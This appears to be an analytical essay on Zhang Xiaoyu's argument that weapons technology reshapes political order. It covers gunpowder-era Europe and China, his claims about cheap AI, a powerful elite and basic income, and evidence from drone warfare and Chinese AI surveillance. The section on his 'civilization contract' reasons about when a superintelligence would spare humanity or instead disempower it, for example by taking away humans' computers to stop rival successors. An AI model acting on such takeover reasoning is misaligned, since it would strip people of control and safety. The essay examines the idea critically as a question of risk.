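# Zhang Xiaoyu on weapons, artificial intelligence and political order

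## Weapons and political order in Technology and Civilization

Zhang Xiaoyu (张笑宇) is a Chinese independent scholar who writes about the history of technology and its effects on politics. He trained in the history of political thought and did his doctoral studies in Germany. In *Technology and Civilization* (技术与文明, 2021), he argues that changes in the technology of violence reshape political order. He has also written companion volumes on commerce and on industry and, in 2025, a book on artificial intelligence.

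Violence technology (暴力技术) means the weapons people use to coerce or kill others, together with the skills and organisation needed to use them. It includes both muskets and the drill that lets two hundred men fire them safely in turn. Political order is the lasting arrangement of who rules, through what institutions, and what rulers owe the ruled. State capacity is a state's ability to carry out its decisions, for example in taxation, policing and war. Technological determinism is the view that technology determines how a society develops more than choice or institutions do. Critics will eventually accuse anyone who argues as Zhang does of holding this view.

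### From the weapon to the institution

Stated that briefly, the thesis does not explain how a weapon could lead to a constitution. The steps that follow are a possible reconstruction of that link, not Zhang's own wording, and the historical cases after them come from other historians.

When a weapon becomes cheaper or dearer, easier or harder to learn, or able to destroy something that used to be safe, it changes who can usefully fight. An armoured horseman needed a warhorse, armour and years of training, which in practice required a landed income, while a musketeer needed some weeks of drill and a gun supplied by somebody else. A ruler who wants musketeers therefore depends less on a few hundred landed families, but he has to find, feed and pay many thousands of ordinary men. He can tax for the money, borrow it, or bargain for it with the people who have it. The method he chooses tends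 to create lasting offices and habits, such as a treasury, a permanent tax or an assembly that expects a hearing before it votes funds.

The last step needs the most scrutiny, because a weapon can require spending without determining who pays for it or what they get in return.

Much of this reasoning predates Zhang. *The nature of war in the fourth industrial revolution* (Chin, 2023) summarises the work of historical sociologists who traced the nation state to the economic costs of conflict. According to Bobbitt's *The Shield of Achilles*, scholars have debated since Max Weber whether a revolution in warfare produced the modern state by creating an acute need for organised finance and administration. Gunpowder is the usual test case because historians have debated it for seventy years and it reached very different societies.

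### Gunpowder in Europe

Geoffrey Parker's *The Military Revolution* (1988) provides the best case for a strong version of the thesis. Medieval walls were tall and fairly thin, built to stop men with ladders. In the fifteenth century, siege artillery made most of them obsolete within a few decades. Italian engineers responded by building fortresses with low, very thick walls backed with earth, and angled bastions from which defenders could fire along every stretch of the wall. Attackers could no longer break in quickly. They had to surround the fortress, dig trenches towards it and wait, often for months, which took far more men. Parker estimates that the armies of the major European states grew about tenfold between 1530 and 1710.

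The cost of modern fortifications could severely strain a small state, as it did Siena. In the 1550s the Italian republic began an ambitious programme of fortification. The works were unfinished when the enemy came, and Siena had too little money left to hire the troops who might have relieved it. It surrendered in 1555 and lost its independence. A large kingdom could have afforded the same walls.

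Still, Parker's own account treats Europe's political map as part of the cause, as well as weapons. As the Hoover Institution summarises him, Europe had no regional hegemon and so was continually at war, which made its rulers willing to adopt new arms from wherever they emerged and improve them. Gunpowder, for example, came from China.

Bobbitt finds it unclear which military revolution brought the modern state into being: the mobile artillery of the sixteenth century, which made castles and moats useless, or the infantry firepower of the seventeenth, which replaced the shock tactics of the pikemen. This uncertainty matters because a historian who is free to choose the weapon after seeing the state could find one to explain almost any state.

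### The same weapon in China

China is evidence against the simple version of this argument. If guns produced the institutions that historians credit to them in Europe, those effects should have appeared first in China, where guns did. Tonio Andrade, a historian at Emory University, has collected the figures in *The Gunpowder Age*. According to Emory University (2016), Ming policy in the late fourteenth century prescribed guns for 10 percent of infantry soldiers, and by the last third of the 1400s this had risen to 30 percent. Europe did not reach such rates until the mid-1500s.

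Historians of Europe have long held that volley fire, in which one rank shoots and retires to reload while the next steps up, played a large part in creating disciplined standing armies, and through them the states that paid for those armies. Chinese troops had used the same drill with crossbows for centuries, and China had a salaried bureaucracy and a land tax many hundreds of years before it had guns. The gun therefore did not create the centralised state in China.

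Kenneth Chase argues in *Firearms: A Global History to 1700* (2003) that firearms improved faster in Europe because of the enemies European armies fought. Early guns were slow to load, inaccurate and almost useless on horseback, but they worked well against walls and blocks of infantry. Western European armies met plenty of both. China's most dangerous enemies were mounted nomads to the north, who had no cities to besiege and could ride away from foot soldiers. The Yongle emperor led five campaigns into Mongolia between 1410 and 1424, but for much of that time the Mongols kept out of reach while his armies used up their supplies. Ming generals therefore had reason to spend money on horses and walls.

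I think Chase's argument seriously weakens strong determinism, because it makes a weapon's value depend on geography and the opponent. It does much less damage to the idea that weapons change the resources needed to exercise power. The same gun was an inexpensive way to exert power against a Burgundian pike square but an expensive and ineffective one against a Mongol raiding party.

Oxford University Press' *The irony of gunpowder* (2016) calls the triumph of settled societies over steppe nomads the most important and enduring change that gunpowder made. This claim and Chase's can both be true, because Chase is explaining why early guns did little on the steppe, and the triumph came later, with better guns and much better supply. The Qing dynasty destroyed the Dzungars, the last great steppe power, in the 1750s, and Peter Perdue's history of that conquest gives much of the credit to the depots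 and grain purchases that kept Qing armies fed far from home. The wide definition of violence technology includes supply, but a chain of granaries is also an achievement of state capacity, so the definition counts part of the supposed effect as a cause.

### War, peace and stagnation

Andrade (歐陽泰) does not dispute that arms mattered, but his own explanation emphasizes how often states fought. In *中國軍事史的模式*, a Chinese-language extract from his book, he complains that the debate over why Europe overtook China has centered on economics, with much work on wages, birth rates and farm yields and too little on war. He holds that China's strength, decline and return can be understood from its past military patterns. When China fought often and against serious rivals, its armies innovated. They had little reason to innovate during the long peace that the Qing enjoyed from the mid-eighteenth century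 until the Opium War of 1839, while European states kept fighting one another and learning from it.

In Zhang's account, walls also mattered. Chinese cities had ramparts of tamped earth many metres thick, which early cannon could barely damage. There was therefore less to gain from building bigger siege guns, and no shock like the one that made Italian engineers redesign their fortifications.

Zhong (2023), in *Stagnation and Degeneration in the History of Science and Technology*, examines crossbows and firearms in ancient China and describes a recurring pattern in which a technology developed to a certain level, stalled for a long time, and gradually degenerated. If a society can let its weapons decay, then society shapes technology at least in part, which counts against the determinist view that technology acts on society from outside.

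Jeremy Black, a British military historian, makes that the centre of his case. He denies that technology is an independent variable, meaning a cause that does not depend on the other factors involved. Since the early 1990s he has argued that the larger changes in European armies came after 1660, later than the classic accounts had them, and happened because governments had grown stronger. France fits his argument well. The crown had put down the Fronde, a series of revolts by nobles and law courts, by 1653. Louis XIV's army of around 400,000 men on paper in the 1690s came a generation later. On this reading, political settlement enabled the crown to pay for the army.

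The publicity for Lockhart's *Firepower* is blunter. It calls the idea that new weapons steadily drive changes in warfare tempting, "but also simplistic and mostly wrong". That sentence is about warfare, but if weapons do not determine even how armies fight, they are unlikely to determine how countries are governed.

### What survives

Three European states faced the same weapons but developed different political orders. The Dutch Republic fought Spain for decades with some of the best-drilled infantry and most modern fortresses on the continent, and it remained a federation of provinces whose merchants voted the taxes and lent the money. In Brandenburg-Prussia, the nobles voted their ruler funds for an army in 1653, and in return he confirmed their power over their peasants. His successors built on this bargain to create one of the most militarised monarchies in Europe. Poland's nobles kept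 their liberties and declined to pay for a large standing army, and a settlement of 1717 capped the army at about 24,000 men. Poland's neighbours divided the country among themselves between 1772 and 1795.

The Dutch and the Prussians paid for similar armies under nearly opposite constitutions, so weapons do not determine institutions. The political scientist Brian Downing, who compared such cases in *The Military Revolution and Political Change* (1992), attributed much of the difference to where the money came from. Rulers who had to extract it from their own peasants tended to break the power of their assemblies, while states with trade, foreign funds or good natural defences could often leave theirs intact.

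The claim that weapons change how hard each political option is to sustain still holds, and Poland shows that it matters. Muskets did not rule out a state run by jealous noblemen with a tiny army, but they made it very hard for such a state to survive between Prussia, Austria and Russia. Where wars are frequent and the losers disappear, this pressure can look much like compulsion after a century or two, because the states that refused to adapt are gone. The pressure weakens and older arrangements last when wars are rare, as under the high Qing. This claim is narrower than the unqualified thesis, and we can use it to predict outcomes only if we know who the enemy is and how often he attacks.

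Zhang may well hold the narrower version. A search found no reply from him to the charge of determinism, and without one it would be unfair to attribute the stronger version to him.

The narrower version also applies to some extent beyond gunpowder. Lockhart observes that for centuries weapons stayed simple enough for any state to equip a respectable army. From around 1870, the rising cost of complicated arms soon left only a handful of great powers able to manufacture the most advanced ones. This cost shifted power by making small states more dependent on those powers for arms, but it did not lead them to adopt any particular kind of regime. Chin thinks the current wave of technology, including artificial intelligence and robotics, is completely reversing the old connection between war and the state.

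## AI, cheap intelligence and the power of a small elite, 2025 to 2026

Zhang's writing on AI starts with the price of intelligence and turns to force late. In *AI文明史·前史* (2025), roughly "A History of AI Civilisation: The Prehistory", and in later texts, he asks what becomes of a society once machines can do most of its thinking for almost nothing. He considers jobs first, and then who holds power when most people's work has lost its market value.

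### Human equivalence

Zhang measures the change by "human equivalence" (人类当量), the number of people whose intellectual output an AI system matches, given its speed and cost. He counts that output in tokens, the small units of text, often parts of words, that a language model produces.

In January 2026 Zhang estimated how much cheaper AI is than human labour. He said a person produces at most 200,000 tokens a day, while a model produces a million in a second for one yuan. At that rate a person would need five days to produce a million tokens, which would cost an employer 500 yuan at his example wage of 100 yuan a day, so the model is 500 times cheaper.

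The same figures give an even larger number for speed. A system that kept up a million tokens a second around the clock would produce 86.4 billion a day, as much as 432,000 people working at their limit. It would cost 86,400 yuan a day, against a wage bill of 43.2 million. (A million a second makes most sense as the output of many copies running at once, which makes no difference to the employer.)

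Zhang's assumptions favor the human worker. A person speaking English at 150 words a minute for sixteen hours would produce 144,000 words, or roughly 190,000 tokens, so his worker is in effect talking for every waking minute. The wage is also low, at 2,200 yuan for a month of 22 working days, which is close to the legal minimum in many Chinese cities. More realistic figures for either output or wage would widen the gap.

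The comparison is weakest on the machine's side, where Zhang acknowledges that meaningful output takes longer and costs more than the raw figure. A useful answer may need long intermediate reasoning, drafts that nobody reads, failed attempts and a person to check the result. If the model uses a hundred times as many tokens as a person would need for the same job, its advantage shrinks from 500:1 to 5:1, and at five hundred times as many it disappears.

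In *未来会变回另一个版本的中世纪？* (2026), the blogger Jiubian (九边) gives rough figures for AI use at Chinese software companies. An ordinary programmer uses between a few hundred and a few thousand yuan's worth a month, while some of the most senior engineers use more than 100,000 yuan's worth and a few use several hundred thousand. According to Jiubian, such an engineer used to need a whole team for checking and testing, which cost from several hundred thousand yuan to a million or more a month, and now needs one or two assistants. Jiubian gives no source for these estimates. If they are accurate, they imply that AI cuts costs by a factor of several, perhaps ten at most, which is enough to persuade a company to break up a team but far less than a factor of 500.

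### From cheap tokens to lost jobs

Zhang reasons from cheap tokens to the loss of 99% of jobs. The most direct link between the two is wages. If a model's tokens were a perfect substitute for a person's, nobody would pay the person more than the model costs, and by Zhang's figures 200,000 tokens cost 0.2 yuan. People might still find work at 0.2 yuan a day, but they could not live on it.

This argument depends almost entirely on whether AI is a "perfect substitute" for human workers. *面对 AI，人类手里还有「什么牌」？* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅 (Huxiu), summarises a podcast discussion between the economists Alex Imas of the University of Chicago and Phil Trammell of Oxford, who treat a job as a chain of tasks. If AI cannot do one of the tasks, employers cannot automate the job, however cheap the others become. Often AI cannot take responsibility. Institutions want a person to blame for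 a bad contract or false accounts, which helps to explain why lawyers, accountants and senior engineers have kept their positions longer than AI's abilities would suggest.

According to the same summary, that protection is temporary because old arrangements will give way once AI is far enough ahead, but demand should last longer for services that people value because a living person provides them, such as live ballet or face-to-face counselling. This supports Zhang's long-run argument, though it makes any particular date for the loss of most jobs hard to defend.

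The token calculation also leaves out physical work. More than a fifth of China's workers are still in farming, and replacing them would take robots. The price of robots, including motors, batteries and repairs, need not fall along with the price of text. A figure of 99% therefore requires a second calculation about machines.

The 99% figure can be compared with the most extreme of several paths that the AI company Anthropic modelled for the American economy to 2030, as 虎嗅 reported in *当AI让GDP暴涨32%，劳动者却可能更穷* (2026). On that path, output is 32.4% higher than it would otherwise have been and unemployment reaches 11.9%, or 17.9% among people who do cognitive work. About 88 of every 100 people in the labour force still have jobs. These paths are scenarios, not forecasts, and they do not rule out more extreme outcomes by 2050.

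Other numbers from the same scenario support Zhang's case better. Labour's share of national income falls from 60% to 45.2%. Total capital income rises by 81.4% and total labour income by 0.5%. A small group of owners could therefore take nearly all the gains from AI while most people still worked, so Zhang's political argument may not depend on the 99% figure.

### The 1% and the 99%

Zhang expects that the 1% will be able to isolate itself from the 99%. The rich have wanted to do this in many periods, but they could not go far because landlords needed tenants and factory owners needed workers. Machines that supply goods and services would remove that need. Zhang therefore sees universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to every member of society, as money the 1% pays everyone else to maintain social stability.

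If he is right that the elite would pay the 99% to keep the peace, they would have no reason to pay more than disorder would cost them. The payment would then depend on how much trouble the 99% could cause, and would not rise just because society had become richer.

The sociologist Sun Liping (孙立平) reaches a bleaker conclusion in *要警惕技术乌托邦主义* (2026). He compares a society living on AI and basic income to the Gulf oil monarchies, which political scientists call rentier states because they live on rent from a resource. A government that does not need to tax its people, unlike those of early modern Europe, does not have to bargain with them or answer to them. Sun thinks that AI could produce the ultimate rentier state, whose citizens would have even less bargaining power than those of the Gulf, and that basic income would buy their obedience.

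Norway and Alaska offer different precedents from the Gulf. Norway had been a democracy for decades before it struck oil in 1969, and it remained one. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth since 1982, and they still vote governors out of office. Rent seems to do the most political damage where institutions were already weak when the money arrived. Countries with the same income from AI could have quite different constitutions, as countries with the same muskets did.

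Zhang's ideas of cheap intelligence and a powerful 1% are also in tension. If a million tokens cost one yuan, they cost that for everybody, and companies competing at that price do not earn large profits from selling them. For a narrow elite to emerge, something else must stay scarce and in few hands, such as chips, energy, land or the best models. According to 虎嗅's summary, Imas and Trammell think AI could resemble electricity, whose benefits spread through the whole economy, or social media, where a few companies collected most of the profit. Much depends on whether freely available models stay within six to nine months of the best ones, and on whether ordinary savers can buy shares in the leading companies, many of which are not on the stock market.

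It is also unclear who the 1% would be. In China they would number about 14 million, too many to act as one and enough to include bitter rivals. Jiubian expects governments to keep the upper hand over technology companies and to use basic income or welfare payments to prevent unrest. If so, the 99% would have to deal with both a class of owners and a state that has its own reasons for wanting order. I think this is the least developed part of Zhang's political argument, because isolation means something different for a shareholder than for a ruling party.

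### Basic jobs and algorithmic superiors

Zhang also argues for universal basic jobs, which would guarantee everyone work, whereas basic income guarantees money. Sun does not propose such jobs, but he gives one reason to want them. He says people get much of their happiness from accomplishment and from feeling valued, and that a long life without purpose harms them.

A basic job gives the worker a routine, colleagues and perhaps some self-respect, but not the old bargaining power. Workers won much of their political influence because they could stop work that somebody needed done. If a government creates a job mainly for the good of the person doing it, a strike does the government very little harm.

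Somebody would also have to assign and assess guaranteed work for hundreds of millions of people. Zhang holds that algorithms can treat people more fairly than human superiors do. The claim has some merit. When a program assigns shifts by a fixed rule, employees don't lose out because a petty boss favours a relative or holds a grudge over a complaint, and that is a real improvement for people who have worked under one.

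Chinese food delivery shows the limits of Zhang's claim. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* (人物) described how the platforms' algorithms kept cutting the time they allowed for deliveries, until riders ran red lights to avoid penalties. The algorithm may well have treated every rider alike, but the company had chosen what it should optimise. An owner can treat workers equally and still impose very harsh terms on all of them. A human superior can at least overlook a breach sometimes, and the people under him know whom to argue with. Zhang's claim would be stronger if he explained who sets the algorithm's goals and how a worker can appeal.

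### Two phrases from June 2026

English readers may come across Zhang through two phrases in a June 2026 translation, "Intelligent-Industrial Complex" and "High-level Middle Ages". The translation's editor wrote the explanation that accompanies them. A search found neither the Chinese wording nor a definition by Zhang, so any reading of the phrases is provisional.

"Intelligent-Industrial Complex" recalls "military-industrial complex", the term President Eisenhower used in 1961 for the armed forces and arms makers, who shared an interest in high military spending. If Zhang intends the echo, the phrase may refer to a similar alliance around AI, but reading a theory of the state into it would be a mistake. His comparison to the Middle Ages is even riskier to interpret, because it is a popular one that people use for different things. Jiubian uses it for a society with a tiny middle class, in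 which the poor live fairly comfortably but have few ways to rise, but his use doesn't show what Zhang means.

### Genghis Khan with atomic bombs

Zhang discusses force in two places in his writing on AI. In one, he imagines Genghis Khan receiving atomic bombs, which would give the Mongols a weapon far beyond their society's ability to govern.

To govern its atomic weapons, the United States placed them under a civilian commission in 1946, began fitting them with coded locks in the 1960s, and opened a direct line to Moscow in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. The Mongol empire did not even have a dependable rule of succession. After the Great Khan Möngke died in 1259, his brothers Kublai and Ariq Böke fought each other for the throne for four years, and if the empire had had atomic bombs, each brother would presumably have controlled some of them.

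Zhang's example also shows a limit to his historical thesis. Gunpowder changed political orders over generations, so rulers had time to copy what worked for their neighbours, but the Khan does not have that time. A sufficiently powerful weapon that arrives suddenly enough might destroy a political order before the order could change.

But the United States had none of those safeguards in the summer of 1945 either. It built them over about the next two decades, with a good deal of luck. The relevant question for AI is therefore how much time a society has to learn, and the example of Genghis Khan does not help answer it. AI also differs from Genghis Khan's bombs because it comes from the societies that must govern it, and they have some years of warning and cheaper, weaker versions to practise on.

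### The civilization contract

In the other argument, humanity is the weaker party. Thomas Hobbes thought that people had reason to make peace because even the weakest could kill the strongest, by a trick or with help from others. Zhang sees that this reasoning fails with a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, because humans could not threaten it. He therefore bases his civilization contract (文明契约) on the superintelligence's fear of its successors. Sooner or later it will face a stronger AI, which would have a precedent for destroying it if it had destroyed the humans who made it. By sparing them, it helps to establish a rule that may one day protect it.

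Pension systems have a similar structure. Workers support old people who cannot force them to, partly because they expect the next generation to do the same for them. The conditions are easier to see in symbols, which are not Zhang's. Let *p* be the chance that a successor able to destroy the superintelligence appears, *d* the amount by which sparing humans improves its chance of being spared, *L* what it would lose if destroyed, and *C* the cost of leaving humans alone. It has a selfish reason to spare them if

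*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*.

If *p* is one half and *d* is one tenth, the superintelligence should spare humanity when doing so means giving up less than a twentieth of everything it has to lose. The attraction of Zhang's idea is that a very powerful system might give up very little by leaving humans alone, so even a faint worry about its successors could be enough reason to spare them.

The problem is that the superintelligence can influence *p*. If it fears stronger successors, its obvious remedy is to prevent anyone from building them, and humans are the most likely builders. The fear that Zhang relies on to protect us could then become a reason to take away our computers, or worse. His argument needs a superintelligence that expects successors and cannot stop them, but it is unclear why a machine with so much power over us would be helpless against the next one.

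*d* may also be close to zero. A successor might ignore precedent, or it might follow the narrower rule "spare earlier AIs", which would protect the superintelligence just as well without protecting humans. If every AI expects the next one to be ruthless, sparing humans does not make an AI any safer, and that expectation is as self-consistent as the expectation of mercy. Zhang's argument shows that a chain of merciful successors could sustain itself once it had started, but it does not show that such a chain would start.

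Zhang's argument assumes that a superintelligence raised on human texts would not be alien to us, and so would be more likely to understand precedent and to fear death. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, took nearly the opposite view in a September 2026 essay, reported by the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha) in *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026). He wrote that developers feed models enormous quantities of human writing, but that the resulting intelligence arises in a very different way from a human brain, and he admitted that no laboratory had solved the problem of monitoring or aligning it. A model can learn from our books how people reason about promises and revenge without having the motives that make people act on that reasoning.

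Even if the contract held, it would promise only survival. Those it protected might have no say in how they lived, just as people spend money to keep rare animals alive without consulting them.

### Where weapons come in

A search found no statements by Zhang on drones, autonomous weapons, military AI or states' use of AI to coerce people. He often gives talks and interviews, so he may have discussed these subjects somewhere. Unless such a statement is found, there is no basis for attributing a theory of AI weapons to him.

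Zhang himself makes the historical argument about violence and, separately, argues that cheap intelligence could free a small elite from the rest of society. His discussion of the atomic bombs and his idea of a civilization contract show that he still thinks about power partly in terms of who can hurt whom. No evidence was found that he connects the two arguments by claiming that AI changes the technology of violence and thereby the political order.

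That connection is an inference, though an easy one to draw from Zhang's own reasoning. If humans cannot bargain with a superintelligence because they cannot threaten it, then the 99% cannot bargain for long with a 1% they cannot threaten. His reading of basic income assumes that the 99% can still threaten the 1%, who would otherwise have no reason to pay for stability. Whether the 99% would keep that power depends on how far machines can replace soldiers and police, and token prices are very weak evidence of that.

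## Drones, surveillance and whether rulers still need the ruled, 2022 to 2026

The works discussed below cover the war in Ukraine, the arms industry, Chinese policing and the risk of coups. None is about Zhang, but their evidence bears on his argument that new violence technology reshapes political order. If he is right, machines that can fight and keep watch should change how much rulers need the people they rule.

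### Soldiers in a drone war

The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence on whether AI reduces the number of people an army needs, because both sides have had strong reasons since 2022 to send machines instead of men. Nearly all the figures come from the Ukrainian government, which benefits when they are large.

Drones now carry out most of Ukraine's strikes on Russian forces. They accounted for 80% of the Russian personnel, vehicles and equipment that Ukraine hit in 2025, according to Osborne (*Ukraine Uses 80% Drones For Russian Target Strikes*), and about 90% by July 2026, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence (*Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets*, 2026). In September the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov put the figure at 95% (Thomas, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, 2026).

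These percentages cover everything a drone can hit, including lorries, antennas and other drones. For people alone, Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, attributes 70% to 80% of Russian casualties to drones. The ministry counted 302,000 such casualties between January and 25 October, according to ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026). The monthly number changed little, from 29,572 in January to 27,072 in June and 32,739 in September. But the total number of targets hit nearly doubled between January and June, from about 105,800 a month to 200,218, so the additional strikes must have hit mostly equipment.

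Russia's total losses rose much faster than the drone count. Ferguson put them at 35,000 a month in mid-2026, while the Ukrainian General Staff estimated a record 68,104 killed and wounded in November, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Troop Losses Hit Record 68,104 in November* (2026). If drones caused about 1,110 casualties a day, as in October, they would account for some 33,400 of November's total, or roughly half. The true share is probably higher, because the drone count includes only strikes that officials verified on video, whereas the total is an estimate. Even so, the fact that drones carry out 95% of strikes does not mean they cause the same share of casualties.

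Weather also still affects drones. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* that the drone forces' daily count of soldiers hit fell from 688 to 437 when Russian troops attacked under fog on 13 November.

The most common weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot wearing a video headset steers into its target. It costs $300 to $400, according to Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower*. Drones that fly farther or carry heavier payloads cost far more. LB.ua's *How is a drone's price calculated?* (2026) puts the FP-2, which can carry a 200-kilogram warhead, at $43,000 to $45,000, and the FP-1, which can fly well over 1,000 kilometres, at $55,000 to $75,000.

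An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without a person deciding each attack. People still piloted most drones in 2025, as the economist Noah Smith noted in Noahpinion's *The future of war is the future of society*, and autonomy often covers only part of a flight. Ukraine's Saker Scout can recognise 64 categories of military equipment and continue an attack after losing its GPS or radio signal, according to Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace. Russia's V2U goes further and identifies targets without an operator. A search found no figure for the share of drones that attack on their own.

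So far, the war has therefore mainly tested cheap aircraft and video links. AI's distinctive contribution would be to replace the pilot, who needs training, must stay fairly near the front and loses control of the drone when the enemy jams its signal.

Drones have already changed where soldiers are positioned. Smith quotes the military analyst Michael Kofman, who found very little Ukrainian infantry at the front in 2025, with more of the casualties among drone crews and supply troops. But Russia has kept sending infantry forward, evidently because its army still thinks it needs them to take ground, even though drones have made them much easier to kill. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, has said that Russian losses of 50,000 a month might make Moscow reconsider the war. According to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Just Lost Nearly 23,000 Troops in 10 Days*, the estimate for November was well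 above that, and Russia was stepping up covert mobilisation.

### The dispute over mass armies

Kingston (2025) argues in the British magazine UnHerd that the political age of the mass army is ending. He thinks that organised citizens' ability to use force has been the central fact of politics since the French Revolution, when France began mass conscription. States that needed millions of soldiers and munitions workers had to win them over, and nationalism, socialism and mass politics developed around that need. If autonomous weapons do the fighting and automated factories build them, he argues, power will pass to the owners of both.

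*Ghost in the Machine*, a 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, argues the opposite, that when technological equals fight for their survival, neither can win with machines alone. Each answers the other's escalation, and both end up needing large numbers of people. Its historical examples include President Eisenhower's reliance on nuclear weapons in the 1950s, which did not help the United States win small wars.

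It also collects old forecasts about robots, including the British analyst John Bassett's 2017 prediction that the American military would have more combat robots than human soldiers by 2025. In 2024 the military still had 1.28 million people on active duty. By mid-2026 the Pentagon had received fewer than 3,000 of the 22,320 systems it had ordered under its drone initiative, according to Urbanski's *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence* (RUSI, 2026).

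The war in Ukraine so far supports *Ghost in the Machine* on the number of soldiers. The two sides are close enough in technology that neither can replace its army with machines, and Ukraine is fighting for its existence. The historical argument is weaker as a forecast, because earlier technological substitutes for soldiers could bomb a town but not occupy it, and robots might eventually do both. Urbanski expects a great deal of robots but reports that they still fail at nine out of ten everyday tasks.

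Kingston's argument has a different weakness. Machines may replace soldiers, as he predicts, but soldiers may not have had much power to lose. Russia was recruiting about 29,000 men a month in mid-2026, by Ferguson's figures. It has attracted them largely with signing bonuses and has given them no greater say in government, much as Prussia built a large army without giving its peasants a say.

Ukraine's government also depends on its citizens, and it has been more responsive to them. In July 2025 it passed a law that weakened two anti-corruption agencies. Street protests followed, and it reversed the law within ten days. Pressure from the European Union also mattered, so the reversal can't be credited solely to the bargaining power that Kingston describes. The contrast suggests that a government's military need for its people helps them most where they can already organise.

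Any political effect may also come late. Smith notes that armies used cannon and muskets for a century or more before states could finance the enormous wars of the 1600s. He expects drones to make war depend more on capital and technical knowledge, partly because soldiers cost more as wages rise. Four years of fighting is too short a time to show what political institutions would follow.

### Cheap weapons and the states that make them

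On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bombers at airfields as far away as Siberia. Its agents had hidden small drones in cargo trucks and driven them deep into Russia. Engineers had used AI to train the drones to recognise the Tu-95 bomber from photographs of one in a Ukrainian museum. They had also trained them to find weak points, such as the fuel tanks in the wings. The drones flew on their own at first, and then human pilots took over.

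Twelve days later Israel launched explosive quadcopters from inside Iran, having used AI to sift intelligence and choose targets. The quadcopters destroyed radars and missile sites just before Israeli aircraft began bombing. Sims gives both accounts in *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State*, published in The New Atlantis.

Just Security says that Ukraine's 117 drones cost about $117,000 and damaged or destroyed more than 40 aircraft worth over $7 billion. On those figures, the aircraft were worth about 60,000 times as much as the drones. American officials estimated that about 20 aircraft were hit and ten of them destroyed. At the same average value of $175 million, the ten destroyed aircraft would be worth $1.75 billion, or about 15,000 times the cost of the drones.

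The drones were also the cheapest part of an operation that Ukraine's security service spent a year and a half preparing. If the agents, trucks and planning had cost an illustrative $50 million, the ratio would fall to 35 to 1. That would still be an excellent return, but only an organisation with $50 million and a competent secret service could achieve it.

Sims thinks such attacks remove the protection that distance used to give large states. Rebels and terrorists could use similar weapons against power stations and water supplies, and governments in places such as Yemen might lose control to warlords or private companies. He expects richer states to respond with pervasive surveillance, which could make them more authoritarian, and to become an "AI Leviathan", a name taken from Thomas Hobbes's all-powerful sovereign.

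His two examples do not establish the first half of that argument, since states carried out both attacks. Syria and Myanmar provide better evidence. Syrian rebels used cheap attack drones in the offensive that overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In Myanmar, resistance groups did well with improvised drones after the 2021 coup, until the junta acquired large numbers of Chinese drones and jammers and recovered much of its advantage. Rebels can gain from a cheap weapon before the government adapts, but they may lose that lead if the government can buy in bulk.

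Cheap weapons do not always favour the attacker. Russia fires Shahed drones that cost up to $50,000 each. Ukraine can shoot one down with a Patriot missile, which costs more than $3 million, or with its own Sting interceptor, which costs about $2,500.

A sustained drone campaign takes far more money and industry than a raid. Ukraine's procurement agency awarded drone contracts worth $7.5 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Kyiv Independent (2026). Just Security reports that almost 89% of Ukrainian drone producers rely on Chinese components. Urbanski says that China makes 90% to 98% of the permanent magnets used in drone motors, and that it installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, about nine times as many as the United States. The Chinese government can therefore influence who else gets to fight with drones.

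Ferguson rejects the idea that drones favour small countries. Leaving nuclear weapons aside, he expects military power to depend on drone factories, AI and data centres, access to training data, and the political ability to use all of these well. The largest states have the most of the first two. Yet in the two wars he discusses, he says Ukraine held off Russia and Iran achieved a strategic victory over the United States. He blames the larger powers' incompetence. That may be correct, but because he counts political ability as a source of power, his theory can be made to fit either result after the fact.

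He also concedes that drone designs, explosives, chips and open AI models are too widespread for anyone to control completely. Urbanski makes a similar point about models whose weights anyone can download and adapt. So small groups will probably be able to carry out more damaging attacks, but only states and their suppliers can replace thousands of drones every day. That gives a ruler with access to factories a large advantage over his own population, provided he can find people or machines to operate what he buys.

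### Policing with fewer police

China has gone furthest in using AI for police work. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, counts 700 million surveillance cameras, one for every two people. Police can use a language model to search hundreds of thousands of them for a description such as a person in a green hoodie. AI also recommends where to send patrols and how many officers an incident requires.

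In March 2025 the computer company Lenovo introduced a city-management system that can carry out decisions as well as suggest them, with Wuyishan and Yichang as its first two cities. Weber imagines what such a system might do after a protest. It could identify everyone who took part, keep them off public transport for two days, and message their friends to warn them away. Officials would step in only when something unusual happened. He does not report that any city has done this.

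These systems save the most labour in surveillance. East Germany's secret police collected more information than its analysts could process, a problem that AI largely removes. AI surveillance also changes the ruler's relationship with his own officials. A local official can hide a riot from Beijing in a written report, but this is harder when central leaders can watch the street themselves. They then need fewer loyal subordinates to tell them what is happening.

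A surveillance state still needs people to act on what it learns. Weber cites the political scientist Minxin Pei, who thinks that millions of informers have done more than cameras or AI to suppress dissent. An officer at the door also intimidates people in a way that a blocked train ticket does not. Robots in China may identify suspicious behaviour, but as of late 2025 they could not arrest anyone, in line with the police maxim "digital assistants, not digital deciders".

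The cameras have not prevented surprises, either. In November 2022 thousands of people in several cities protested against covid lockdowns, after a fire in Ürümqi killed ten people. Two years later tens of thousands of students took up cycling the 65 kilometres from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng at night. Officials watched the rides for weeks but misjudged what they meant, then abruptly banned them after the crowds blocked the highway.

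Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, add that recorded incidents of dissent in China have continued to rise as surveillance has grown. This is good evidence against total control, but it does not show how many protests there would have been without the cameras. Many of these protests are about unpaid wages, seized land or pollution, and a government can survive many of them if they stay local. The 2022 protests did spread, and the government dropped most of its covid controls within weeks, although the virus was also spreading and the lockdowns were badly damaging the economy.

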